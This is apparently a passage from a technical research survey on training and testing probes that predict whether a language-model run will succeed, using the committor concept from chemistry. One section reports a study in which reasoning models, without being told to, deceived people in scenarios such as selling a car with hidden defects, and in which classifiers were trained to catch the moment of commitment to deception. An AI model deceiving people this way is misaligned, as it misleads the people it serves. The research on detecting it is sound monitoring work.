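The largest data set in the study contains about 80,000 attempts at 3,591 programming tasks by three models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the agent's behaviour in its first few turns and compared them with one that used only the same model's failure rate on the same task.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
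| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that never saw the run has by far the highest pooled AUROC. Early monitors that other researchers had published or released did no better within a task, scoring about 0.50 to 0.55. One reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action. By the study's estimate, stopping unpromising runs early would become worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

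Linear probes on the agent's activations also did little better than chance at predicting the outcome within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed the activations at the last token after one, three, five and ten turns, from four layers of two open models. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The same activations almost perfectly predicted which software project the agent was working on, so they did contain information about the task. The probing procedure also worked, since it scored 1.000 when the researchers gave it a feature that encoded the outcome. The data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for the first model, but not a weaker signal.

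Information about the individual run appears later. Among attempts that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across 17 models on another benchmark, it was higher for weaker agents, with 0.83 for the weakest and slightly below 0.5 for the two strongest. The failures of strong agents may be harder to spot, although the models also differ in other ways.

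#### Predicting success after four tokens

The strongest evidence against this pessimistic view comes from studies in which success can be predicted almost as soon as reasoning begins. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answer 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the final layer predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. Next-token uncertainty and text length were much weaker predictors.

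Problem difficulty could explain much of the probe's performance. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one is right 76.5% of the time, about as often as the probe, and has an AUROC of 0.77. David's probe has a higher AUROC overall, and it still scores 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone. But problems also vary in difficulty within each half, so these scores do not show that the probe detects anything about the individual attempt.

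David's data cannot show this because he used greedy decoding and ran each problem only once. The prompt alone determined every token, so the activations at the fourth token could add no information about the run beyond what was implicit in the prompt. With one run per problem, w is zero, and there are no within-problem pairs to compare.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt the probe using 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, sampled from another small reasoning model. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496, and this score stayed at chance at all ten positions Bulut tested, up to token 512.

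Bulut also tested how well one can predict, without reading a solution, whether it succeeds. Across 192,000 public solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, checking whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.873. Most problems had only one other attempt to check.

David's probe kept an AUROC of around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens, but Bulut's reconstruction did not reproduce this. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.59 by token 16 and about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut suggests that the activations reflect the prompt at first, and do so less as the model writes. The two studies used different models and decoding procedures, so it is unclear why the signal lasted longer in David's.

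The probes also found a little information about individual attempts. A probe that Bulut trained on differences between solutions to the same problem was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes fitted to each of the 22 problems gave high scores, from 0.78 to 0.92, on three of them. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little or no reasoning, which was visible from the start. The three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures. So problem difficulty explains most of the early prediction in Bulut's data, and probably much of it in David's, but some failures are detectable in the first few tokens.

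### Running the committor test within one prompt

A low within-task AUROC may mean that the probe misses differences in committor between runs, or that the committors hardly differ yet. Suppose that after five turns, half of the runs of a task have a committor of 0.5 + d and the other half 0.5 − d. Even predicting from the exact committors would give a within-task AUROC of only 0.5 + d. If the early turns move the committor by one percentage point in either direction, the best possible score is 0.51, about what the early probes achieve. Comparing outcomes can't distinguish the two explanations, so we need rollouts, in which we restart several runs of one task from the same turn, many times each, to see whether their committors differ.

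The committor test needs the same precaution, because a probe that responds only to the prompt can pass a test that mixes prompts. Suppose the probe always outputs the prompt's success rate. Before the model has written anything, all runs of a prompt have the same committor, so the probe passes with σ = 0, where σ is the standard deviation of the committor among prefixes with the same probe output. As the runs continue, their committors spread out, but their average stays equal to the prompt's success rate, so the probe remains calibrated. For prompts with a success rate of 0.5, σ grows from 0 to 0.5 by the time all runs have finished. A test that uses only early prefixes won't detect this growth.

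To check whether a probe tracks the run or only the prompt, one can sample many runs of a single prompt, take prefixes from different points in them, and estimate each prefix's committor. If the probe tracks the run, prefixes with higher probe values will have higher committors, and prefixes with the same value will have similar ones. A probe that responds only to the prompt gives all these prefixes the same value, although their committors range from 0 to 1.

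A test across prompts is still necessary. On a level set of the probe, the variance of the committor is the variance between the prompts' averages plus the average variance within a prompt. For example, prefixes with the same probe value might have an average committor of 0.3 for one prompt and 0.7 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. Each prompt alone would meet the limit of 0.15 that Peters suggests, but the two combined in equal numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.22.

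The test also requires prefixes whose outcome is still undecided. Bulut's experiments suggest that these are not rare on problems of medium difficulty. He took 148 prefixes from which a model had succeeded in one to three of four continuations, and generated four more continuations from each. Of these prefixes, 58% again had both successes and failures among the four new continuations.

Bulut also shows that the length limit for rollouts can affect the result. When one small model had about 1,000 tokens to finish its reasoning, it seemed to have breakthroughs partway through some problems and usually succeeded after them. With about 4,000 tokens, it solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The committor of an early prefix depends on how many tokens the model has left, so rollouts should use the same limit as normal use.

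### Information missing from the activation

A probe usually reads the activations of one layer at one token, but what the model writes next depends on the whole prefix. For each new token, the attention mechanism uses stored activations from all the earlier tokens. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final layer's activations at the latest token alone, but those activations don't have to determine anything about the tokens after that.

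Suppose a model has written two partial solutions to the same problem. One calculated 24, which is correct, and the other calculated 25, but both end with a sentence about checking the units. The number does not matter for the next word, so the activations at the end of the two partial solutions may be almost identical. When the model later states its answer, it will copy the number from the earlier text. The partial solution with 24 might therefore have a committor of 0.9, and the one with 25 a committor of 0.1.

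No probe on those activations could separate the two prefixes, regardless of its flexibility or training data. Separating them requires reading other layers or tokens as well. There is a formal definition of when an activation contains enough information, and it matters most when training a probe on rollouts.

#### Moving one activation to another run

Copying a single activation into another run can show what it contains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with pairs of runs on the same question, one in which the model reasons step by step and one in which it answers directly. Copying one activation from the reasoning run into the direct run recovered the answer for an average of 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

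Most single activations were therefore not enough to produce the answer the full reasoning leads to. This does not prove that they all lacked the information, because the direct run may have been unable to use what some of them contained. Others came from early in the reasoning, before the model had worked anything out.

#### Adding information from attention

If the latest activation omits information relevant to the outcome, other measurements of the network should improve the forecast. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide some evidence of this in *The Point of No Return*, a large study of deception. They put four reasoning models in situations where deceiving someone would be useful, such as selling a used car with hidden defects, without asking the models to deceive. They cut the reasoning at about 1.46 million sentence boundaries and generated 50 continuations from each to estimate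 the probability of a deceptive outcome.

They then trained classifiers to detect sentences that raised this probability by more than 0.3. Some classifiers received the final layer's activations at the latest token. Others received summaries of the model's attention, such as whether the latest token attended mainly to the current sentence or to earlier text. They trained each classifier on four kinds of situation and tested it on a fifth. The table gives the AUROC.

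| Model | Activations | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |

Classifiers that used both attention summaries and activations did better than those that used activations alone for three of the four models, with almost no difference for the fourth. This could be because the latest activations lacked something relevant, but the attention summaries may instead have made the same information easier to learn or carry over to a new situation. Another limitation is that the classifiers predicted sudden changes in the odds, not the odds themselves.

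#### Information the model may not use

A probe may also detect information that has little influence on the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds multi-digit numbers. Linear probes could detect from its activations whether there was a 1 to carry into a given column. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a matching problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. This never produced the expected answer in 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases.

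The failure does not show that the model does not use what the probe reads, because the model may store the carry in several places or in a form that these methods cannot change. A direction that steers poorly, or even a by-product, can still predict the outcome as long as it varies with whatever the model uses.

### Data for a direct test

Researchers have already collected much of the data needed to test a probe against the committor. Zhou et al. and Subhnil et al. both estimated committors from rollouts, but for other purposes.

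Merrill and Srivastava's data come closest. With 50 continuations per prefix, the standard error at q = 0.5 is 0.07, small enough to distinguish a good coordinate from a bad one. One could run the test on these data without new rollouts by computing a probe value for every prefix.

Merrill and Srivastava concentrated their sampling around the sharpest changes in each run, so the result would apply to an unusual set of prefixes. A test within one prompt would also need more data, because they kept only one honest and one deceptive run from each starting situation. At 14 or 15 prefixes per run, that leaves about 29 prefixes to cover all the probe's values.

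## Training a probe on the outcomes of unfinished runs

An obvious fix is to train the probe on intermediate states instead of end states. Each training example is a prefix of a sampled complete run, labeled with how that run ended. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses this method to decide when a model should abandon an answer. It labels every prefix of a run 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then trains a small neural network to predict the label from the activations. This requires no extra rollouts, because each label comes from the run itself.

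A single outcome gives little information about a prefix's committor, but a probe is trained on many prefixes, and we can work out what it learns on average.

### What the best possible probe computes

Let Y be the outcome of a run, 1 for B and 0 for A. Let h be the activations at a prefix and g(h) the probability that the probe assigns to B. We fit the probe with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Examples are the Brier score and the log loss used in logistic regression, which is −ln g if Y = 1 and −ln(1 − g) if Y = 0. Subhnil and colleagues prove which probe is best, and their proof amounts to the following steps.

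1. Take all training prefixes with the same activations h, and let m be the share of them whose run ended in B. Their average log loss is −m ln g − (1 − m) ln(1 − g).
2. The derivative of this expression with respect to g is zero only at g = m, so the best output for these prefixes is m, which is E[Y | h].
3. If the probe can take any form, it can choose its output for each h separately. The best probe overall is therefore E[Y | h].
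4. For each prefix, Y averages to the committor q. Since the prefix determines h, averaging Y over all prefixes with activations h gives the same result as averaging q over them.

The best probe is therefore

g*(h) = E[q | h]

This equals q only if all prefixes with the same activations have the same committor. Subhnil and colleagues call this condition *representation sufficiency*, meaning that the activations retain everything in the prefix that helps predict the outcome. They did not test whether it holds, and they note that activations from two layers at one token may well lose some of this information.

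The condition fails for the two partial solutions from the previous section, which have almost the same activations but committors of 0.9 and 0.1. If both are equally common in the training data, the probe's best output for either is 0.5. If the correct one is three times as common, the best output is 0.7. More data or longer training would not help the probe separate them.

The best probe's output is the average committor of the prefixes that receive that output, so the probe is calibrated even when the activations do not fully determine the committor. A calibration check therefore cannot detect the missing information. The committor test can, because it measures how much the committor varies among prefixes with the same probe output. For the best probe, all of this variance comes from differences between prefixes with the same activations.

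### The restriction to a linear probe

A linear probe has only one weight per activation, so it cannot fit its output to each h separately. Suppose one activation z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in a quarter, a half and a quarter of the prefixes. The committor is 0.9 when z is 0 and 0.1 otherwise. The activation determines the committor, but the best linear probe gives z no weight because the committor is equally low at −1 and 1. The probe's output is 0.5 for every prefix, while the committors have a standard deviation of 0.4.

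Training on outcomes works better in the two-variable example from earlier, where the committor is (1 + v)/2 and a second activation u equals v plus noise that vanishes in the end states. A linear probe fitted to the outcomes of undecided states gives all its weight to v, because u adds only zero-mean noise once v is known. If u and v swapped roles, the same procedure would give all the weight to u. The outcomes of undecided states therefore distinguish these two systems, which end-state data cannot do.

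This repair requires enough undecided states in the training data. Suppose that u and v each vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the end states, that the noise constant c is 3, and that a share p of the training states is undecided. For a probe fitted by least squares, the weights on u and v are in the ratio

0.16(1 − p) : 0.16(1 − p) + 1.6p

Here 0.16 is the variance of each activation within an end state, and 1.6 is the average variance of the noise in u among undecided states.

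| Undecided share of the training states | Share of the weight on u | Standard deviation of q on the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 22% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

When 5% of the training states are undecided, the probe is hardly better than one trained on end states alone. Training on random prefixes of complete runs may therefore help little if the outcome is already settled for most of those prefixes.

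A simple way to remove settled prefixes is to exclude those that already contain an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Of 530 test responses, 412 had not stated an answer within 48 tokens. A probe on the activations achieved an AUROC of 0.758 in predicting whether these would end correctly, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The probe's AUROC is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, and it partly reflects how hard each question is.

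### One outcome or many per prefix

We can generate K rollouts from each prefix and train the probe on the fraction that end in B, instead of on a single outcome. The best possible probe stays the same because this fraction also has mean q. The variance of the label falls from q(1 − q) to q(1 − q)/K, but each prefix now requires K continuations.

If the total number of rollouts is fixed, it is better to spread them over more prefixes. Suppose a probe has to learn the average committor μ of a group of prefixes that it cannot tell apart, and their committors have a standard deviation of σ. With M rollouts in total and K per prefix, the variance of the estimated average is

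[μ(1 − μ) + (K − 1)σ²]/M

With M = 1,000, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.016 for 1,000 prefixes with one rollout each and 0.068 for 20 prefixes with 50 rollouts each. The calculation assumes independent outcomes, so it does not apply to multiple prefixes from a single run, which all share one outcome.

Repeated rollouts can take a lot of computation in molecular simulations. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020) used 200,000 short simulations to measure the committors of 2,000 configurations of alanine dipeptide, with 100 simulations for each. Peters and Trout had avoided this with *aimless shooting*, which starts trajectories from configurations near the transition state and records only where each one ends. Ma and Li note that this saves computation but reduces accuracy. Each configuration's committor is indeed estimated less accurately, but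 a fit to many configurations averages out much of the noise.

Committor values near 0 or 1 are hard to estimate with either kind of label. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) shows that when the committor q is small, an estimate from n trajectories has a relative error of about 1/√(nq). At q = 0.01, even 100 rollouts give an error about as large as the committor itself.

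Single outcomes are enough only for training. The committor test still requires several rollouts per prefix.

### A study of failed reasoning

Subhnil and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what such probes learn. They gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open reasoning model. Each version attempted nearly every problem four times. The researchers divided each *trace*, the reasoning from one attempt, into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every incorrect trace, they generated 8 or 16 rollouts from the problem alone, from the ends of the first two steps, and from the end of every second step after that.

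A prefix counted as recoverable if more than 10% of the rollouts from it, or from a later prefix in the same trace, reached the right answer. This definition divides the incorrect traces into three types. The table gives the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model (8B).

| Type of failure | Definition | Share of incorrect traces | Missed by the confidence probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Unrecoverable from the start | 53% | 80% |
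| Single-step failure | Recoverable at first, then unrecoverable from one step onwards | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | Recoverable at every prefix tested, but wrong in the end | 9% | 47% |

#### The confidence probe

The *confidence probe* in the table learned only from final labels, with every step of a trace given the same label. It is a small transformer network, so it is not restricted to linear functions. At the final step, it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about one to two percentage points on average. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77.

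A miss is an incorrect trace that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct. The probe can miss most failures and still be calibrated because only about 17% of the 8B traces were incorrect. Many correct traces get the same scores as the missed failures, so the share of traces that are correct at each score can still match that score.

The probe also put two types of failure in the wrong order. By definition, a near miss has a higher rollout rate at its last tested prefix than a single-step failure, so a probe that tracked the committor would give near misses higher scores. For the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a randomly chosen single-step failure above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, possibly because a trace that has settled on a wrong answer has activations much like those of the many traces that settled on a right one. E[q | h] would then be high for both.

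After adjusting for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, Subhnil and colleagues still found that the probe missed single-step failures more often than near misses. The difference was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 4B model. They had set 8 points in advance as the smallest effect that would count, so the 4B result fell short.

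#### A probe trained on rollout rates

A second probe, the *combined probe*, used the same activations. Its labels were the rollout rates for incorrect traces and the final label for correct ones. It scored single-step failures above near misses with probability 0.40, so it ranked the two groups in the right order, but only weakly. Its AUROC for predicting the final answer was about 0.025 lower than the confidence probe's. Choosing between the probes by AUROC would therefore have selected the confidence probe, which ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

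Rollout labels may not have caused the reversal, because the two probes also differ in which steps they can combine, how much weight each step gets and how long they were trained. Subhnil and colleagues did not train a probe with the confidence probe's design on the combined probe's labels, which would have separated the effect of the labels from these other differences.

The mixed labels are also biased estimates of the committor. Suppose many runs pass through a prefix with q = 0.5. Half succeed and give it the label 1. The other half fail and give it a rollout rate that averages 0.5, so the average label is 0.75. The combined probe gave more weight to labels based on more rollouts, which reduces this average to about 0.56 with eight rollouts. The average label still rises with q, so the bias mainly affects calibration rather than the order of the prefixes.

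#### Finding the decisive step

The researchers also tried to find the step at which a single-step failure became unrecoverable. They compared their probes with a *length rule*, which picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the correct step in 46.9% of traces. A probe trained to find this step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained on rollout rates, which reached 43% compared with 50% for the rule. Averaging five of the 4B probes trained to find the step beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training schemes.

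The probe trained on rollout rates also had a larger average absolute error than a prediction of zero for every prefix. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because training on the log loss rewards predicting the mean, and even an accurate prediction of the mean can have a larger absolute error than a prediction of zero. For example, if 80% of prefixes have a rate of 0 and the rest have a rate of 0.5, always predicting the mean of 0.1 gives an average absolute error of 0.16, while always predicting zero gives 0.10.

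Noise in the labels may explain much of the failure to find the decisive step. A prefix with a true committor of 0.05 has at least one success in eight rollouts about a third of the time, which puts its estimated rate at 0.125 or higher, above the threshold for being recoverable. In a separate set of rollouts for the 4B model, 818 failures were labeled single-step. Of the 815 that were also in the main set, 84 were labeled as a different type there. Subhnil and colleagues consider this noise the main limitation. They also found that, for about half of the traces, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

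The rollouts had a limit of 4,096 tokens, whereas the original attempts had about 16,000. Some prefixes may therefore count as unrecoverable only because the model ran out of tokens.

### Success rates and patched runs as labels

Linear probes can partly predict a model's success rate on a problem before the model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models solved competition problems, using 50 attempts per problem for smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. They fitted linear probes to predict these rates from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rates order the problems identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

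| Model | Linear probe | Word frequencies in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The decline with reasoning effort makes sense if the outcome increasingly depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. Noisy labels may also contribute. With five attempts per problem, the model gets a perfect score 77% of the time on a problem with a true success rate of 0.95 and 44% of the time on one with a rate of 0.85, so the measured order of two such problems is unreliable.

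Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no outcome is easier to predict than a success rate, because probes for such outcomes mostly had AUROCs above 0.7. But chance level is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for rank correlation, so the AUROCs are not directly comparable with the rank correlations for success rates. The probes also use only the prompt, which is the first prefix of each run. Forecasting an ongoing run requires labels for later prefixes, such as the distributions of final answers to which Zur and colleagues fitted their probe.

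*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a different kind of label. It trains linear probes to predict whether copying an activation from a reasoning run into a direct-answer run leads to the right answer. On held-out questions, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes also worked to some extent on unseen tasks, with averages of 0.71 and 0.67 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 and 0.62 for different types.

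This label measures what one activation can do in another context, which is not the committor of the original prefix. If the activation omits a number that the model will later copy from its text, the original run can still read that number but the direct run cannot. The label can therefore be 0 even when the original run is almost certain to succeed. The AUROCs also compare activations from different questions, and some questions are easier to answer directly, so a probe could score well by recognizing the easier questions. This is unlikely to explain every result, since Llama answered only 0.4% of the multi-step arithmetic questions correctly without reasoning, yet the probe for that task had an AUROC of 0.88.

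### How chemists fit the committor

#### Likelihood of the observed outcomes

Peters and Trout developed a method that is almost identical to training a linear probe on the outcomes of unfinished runs. As *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* explains, their coordinate s is a weighted sum of molecular properties, and they model the committor as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). They start trajectories from many configurations and choose the weights that make the observed outcomes most likely:

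L = ∏ q(s) over configurations that reached B × ∏ (1 − q(s)) over configurations that reached A

The negative logarithm of L is the total log loss, so the method is logistic regression. Its training data come from the transition region instead of the end states used for the classifier coordinates in the previous sections.

The method also works with precomputed committors. In *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) replace the outcomes 0 and 1 with rollout rates and the weighted sum with a neural network. They describe the resulting loss as generalising Peters and Trout's likelihood.

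The coordinate with the highest likelihood is only the best of the candidates considered, and it may still be a poor one. Minh and Sarupria therefore compared several candidate coordinates for salt crystallisation by likelihood and then ran the committor test on the best one.

Informative configurations are hard to find, since nearly all configurations of a molecule have a committor close to 0 or 1. A method called AIMMD deals with this by alternating between fitting and sampling. According to *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026), AIMMD fits a neural network to the outcomes so far and picks new starting points whose estimated committor is near 0.5. The new outcomes then improve the estimate.

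#### Adding the dynamics to the end states

Variational methods need no outcomes from intermediate states. They fix q at 0 in A and 1 in B and look for the function between them that minimises a quantity computed from the dynamics. One such quantity is the average squared change over a short time:

E[(q(x at time t + τ) − q(x at time t))²]

For the unbiased walker on positions 0 to 10, this means minimising the sum of the squared differences in q between neighbouring positions. The sum is smallest when all ten differences are equal, which gives the correct committor, q = k/10. A classifier trained on end states uses the same labels but no information about the steps in between. End-state data are therefore useful for finding the committor if they are combined with the dynamics.

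However, Pigeon and colleagues point out that the variational form is valid only for time-reversible dynamics. Text generation is not reversible, so minimising the squared changes can give the wrong committor. Suppose the next token is "Sorry" or "Sure" with equal probability, and each word determines the outcome, which arrives one step later. The true committor is 0.5 before the word, 0 after "Sorry" and 1 after "Sure". Minimising the squared changes gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 instead, because two changes of 0.25 have a smaller sum of squares than one change of 0.5.

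An alternative that works for any Markovian system is to require that the committor of each state equal its average after the next step. To measure violations of this rule, one can run two independent continuations from a state, compute the change in the estimated committor along each, and multiply the two changes. The average product for a state is the square of its average change, so random changes that cancel out add nothing to the measure. In the example, only the true committor brings this measure to zero.

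*Temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, uses the same rule. It moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the next state, and the estimate for the last state towards the actual outcome. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on a language model's activations in this way, arguing that a probe fitted directly to the final reward may rely on fixed features of the question. Temporal-difference learning does not entirely rule this out, because a probe that gives every prefix of a run the prompt's success rate is consistent from step to step and has an error only at the last state, where its estimate is compared with the outcome.

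### A procedure for language models

These results suggest the following procedure for building a probe and checking whether it is a committor coordinate.

1. **Define the committor.** Fix the decoding settings, the length limit and the method of judging outcomes, and use them throughout.

2. **Split the prompts.** Put all runs of a prompt in either the training set or the test set. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by trace instead, 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with the training data. The AUROC hardly changed, but the adjusted difference between single-step failures and near misses for the 4B model rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

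3. **Sample several runs per prompt.** Prompts with both outcomes are the most useful for learning what distinguishes one run from another. By a formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give, r attempts at a prompt with success rate q include both outcomes with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. With q = 0.1 and ten attempts, this is about 65%.

4. **Collect undecided prefixes.** Generate a few rollouts from each candidate prefix and keep those with mixed outcomes, or use an earlier probe to find prefixes with scores near 0.5. Then generate new rollouts for the labels. Reusing the old ones would bias the labels. For example, a prefix with a committor of 0.1 that passes a filter of one to three successes in four has an average success rate of 0.29 in those four rollouts.

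5. **Fit the probe.** Use the log loss with one new outcome per prefix, and take prefixes from as many runs and prompts as possible.

6. **Run the committor test on held-out prompts.** Test several probe values, correct for sampling noise, and repeat the test within single prompts.

If a histogram is wide, one can train a neural network on the same activations and test it on the same prompts. A much narrower histogram for the network means the restriction to a linear function was the problem. If the histogram is still wide, the next step is to add activations from other layers and earlier tokens, since the original ones may not contain enough information about the outcome.

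## When separating the end states is enough

An accurate probe that fails the committor test may still do everything its users need. Many applications don't require predicting what an undecided state will do next, so training or testing a probe on rollouts for them would waste computation. The table sorts common uses by what they require.

| Use | What the probe has to get right | Suitable check |
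|---|---|---|
| Labelling finished replies | The label of each end state | Endpoint accuracy |
| Estimating how often an outcome occurs | At most the average committor at each probe value | Comparison with complete runs |
| Raising an alarm at a fixed level of risk | Whether each state's committor is above that level | Committor test at the alarm threshold |
| Finding the moment of commitment or choosing when to intervene | The committor of each state along a run | Committor test at several probe values |

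### Labelling finished replies

Suppose a company wants to know what share of last month's requests its model refused. Every reply is finished, so its committor is either 0 or 1, and endpoint accuracy is the right measure of the probe.

The company can even correct for the probe's mistakes. Let t be the share of refusals that the probe labels as refusals, f the share of compliant replies that it wrongly labels as refusals, and o the share of all replies that it labels as refusals. The true share of refusals is then

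(o − f)/(t − f)

With t = 0.99, f = 0.01 and o = 0.059, the true share is 5%. The correction works as long as the probe has the same error rates on the new replies as on the test set.

### Estimating how often switches happen

A forecast of how many unfinished replies will end in compliance concerns the future, but it still does not require the committor of each one. Let c(r) be the average committor of the states with probe value r. The overall probability of compliance is

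P(B) = E[q(x)] = E[c(r(x))]

because averaging first within each level set and then over all of them gives the same result as averaging over all states at once. Suppose 1,000 prefixes share a probe value, half with a committor of 0.9 and half with 0.1. Assigning 0.5 to all of them correctly predicts about 500 compliant replies, although it is wrong by 0.4 for every single prefix. The spread that causes the grouping loss cancels out in the total.

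The cancellation depends on the mix of states. If next month only one prefix in ten has a committor of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average falls to 0.18, and the old figure of 0.5 is far too high. A committor coordinate would not have this problem, because it gives different values to prefixes with different committors.

#### Rates in chemistry

Chemists calculate reaction rates by counting how often a system crosses a dividing surface between the reactants and the products, then correcting for crossings that do not lead to a reaction. *Optimal choice of dividing surface for the computation of quantum reaction rates* notes that the rate is the same for any surface that separates the two. The choice of surface affects only how much computation is needed.

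A better committor coordinate can make a worse dividing surface. Ruoff discusses the sodium and chloride ions that Mullen and colleagues studied. With the distance between the ions as the coordinate, the transmission coefficient, which corrects the rate for crossings back, was 0.29. With a coordinate chosen to predict the committor more accurately, it fell to about 0.07. Counting crossings alone would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 3.4 with the first coordinate and 14 with the second. After the correction, both should give the same rate.

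Forward flux sampling also tolerates an imperfect coordinate. It builds up transitions in stages, each of which starts from configurations that reached the previous one. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) explains that the coordinate need not be the true reaction coordinate. But a poor coordinate wastes effort on configurations with little chance of reaching the next stage, and may give wrong results when few paths are sampled.

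#### A magnet that reverses

The clearest evidence that a rate can be right when the committors are wrong comes from the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. In *Learned Committors as Reaction Coordinates for Nucleation Rates*, Naguszewski and Quigley (2026) simulated it on a 64 × 64 grid of spins that each point up or down. Nearly all spins start pointing down, while a magnetic field favours up. Small clusters of up spins usually shrink, but a large enough one spreads and reverses the whole magnet.

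To measure the committor, they ran 4,096 simulations from each of many states, which gives a standard error of at most 0.008. They then trained a neural network on about 2,000 such states for each combination of temperature and field. In every combination, fewer than 5% of the network's predictions were off by more than 2.5 percentage points.

They compared the network with the size of the largest cluster of up spins. This size separates the end states by definition, since the reversed state begins where the cluster fills half the grid. A curve fitted to predict the committor from cluster size was often inaccurate for individual states. In one example, the curve predicted 0.226 for a state with a true committor of 0.481, while the network predicted 0.487. The state contained several clusters close enough to merge, which the size of the largest one does not reflect.

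Both coordinates nevertheless gave rates close to those from direct simulation. Naguszewski and Quigley calculated the rates with Markov state models. They divided each coordinate into bins, used short simulations to estimate the probability of moving between bins, and used these transition probabilities to calculate the average time to reach the end state. Each transition probability is an average over many states in a bin, so states closer to reversing than their cluster size suggests can offset others that are further away. In the simulations, the average prediction among states with the same true committor was approximately right.

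The length of the short simulations also matters. If the states in a bin differ, the next move depends partly on how the system reached the bin, and a Markov state model doesn't account for this. The dependence fades over longer simulations, so Naguszewski and Quigley lengthened theirs until the model's slowest timescale stopped changing.

#### How far the result extends

Naguszewski and Quigley conclude that a coordinate for calculating rates must separate the end states reliably but need not give the right committor for every state. They recommend cluster size only "in this particular system", and cluster size did somewhat worse than the network when reversals were fastest. They expect the network to be more useful for materials where cluster size is known to fail, such as those with competing crystal structures.

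The experiment also does not show that separation alone is enough, because cluster size both separated the end states and followed the average committor between them. A stricter test would use a coordinate that separated the end states equally well but got this average wrong.

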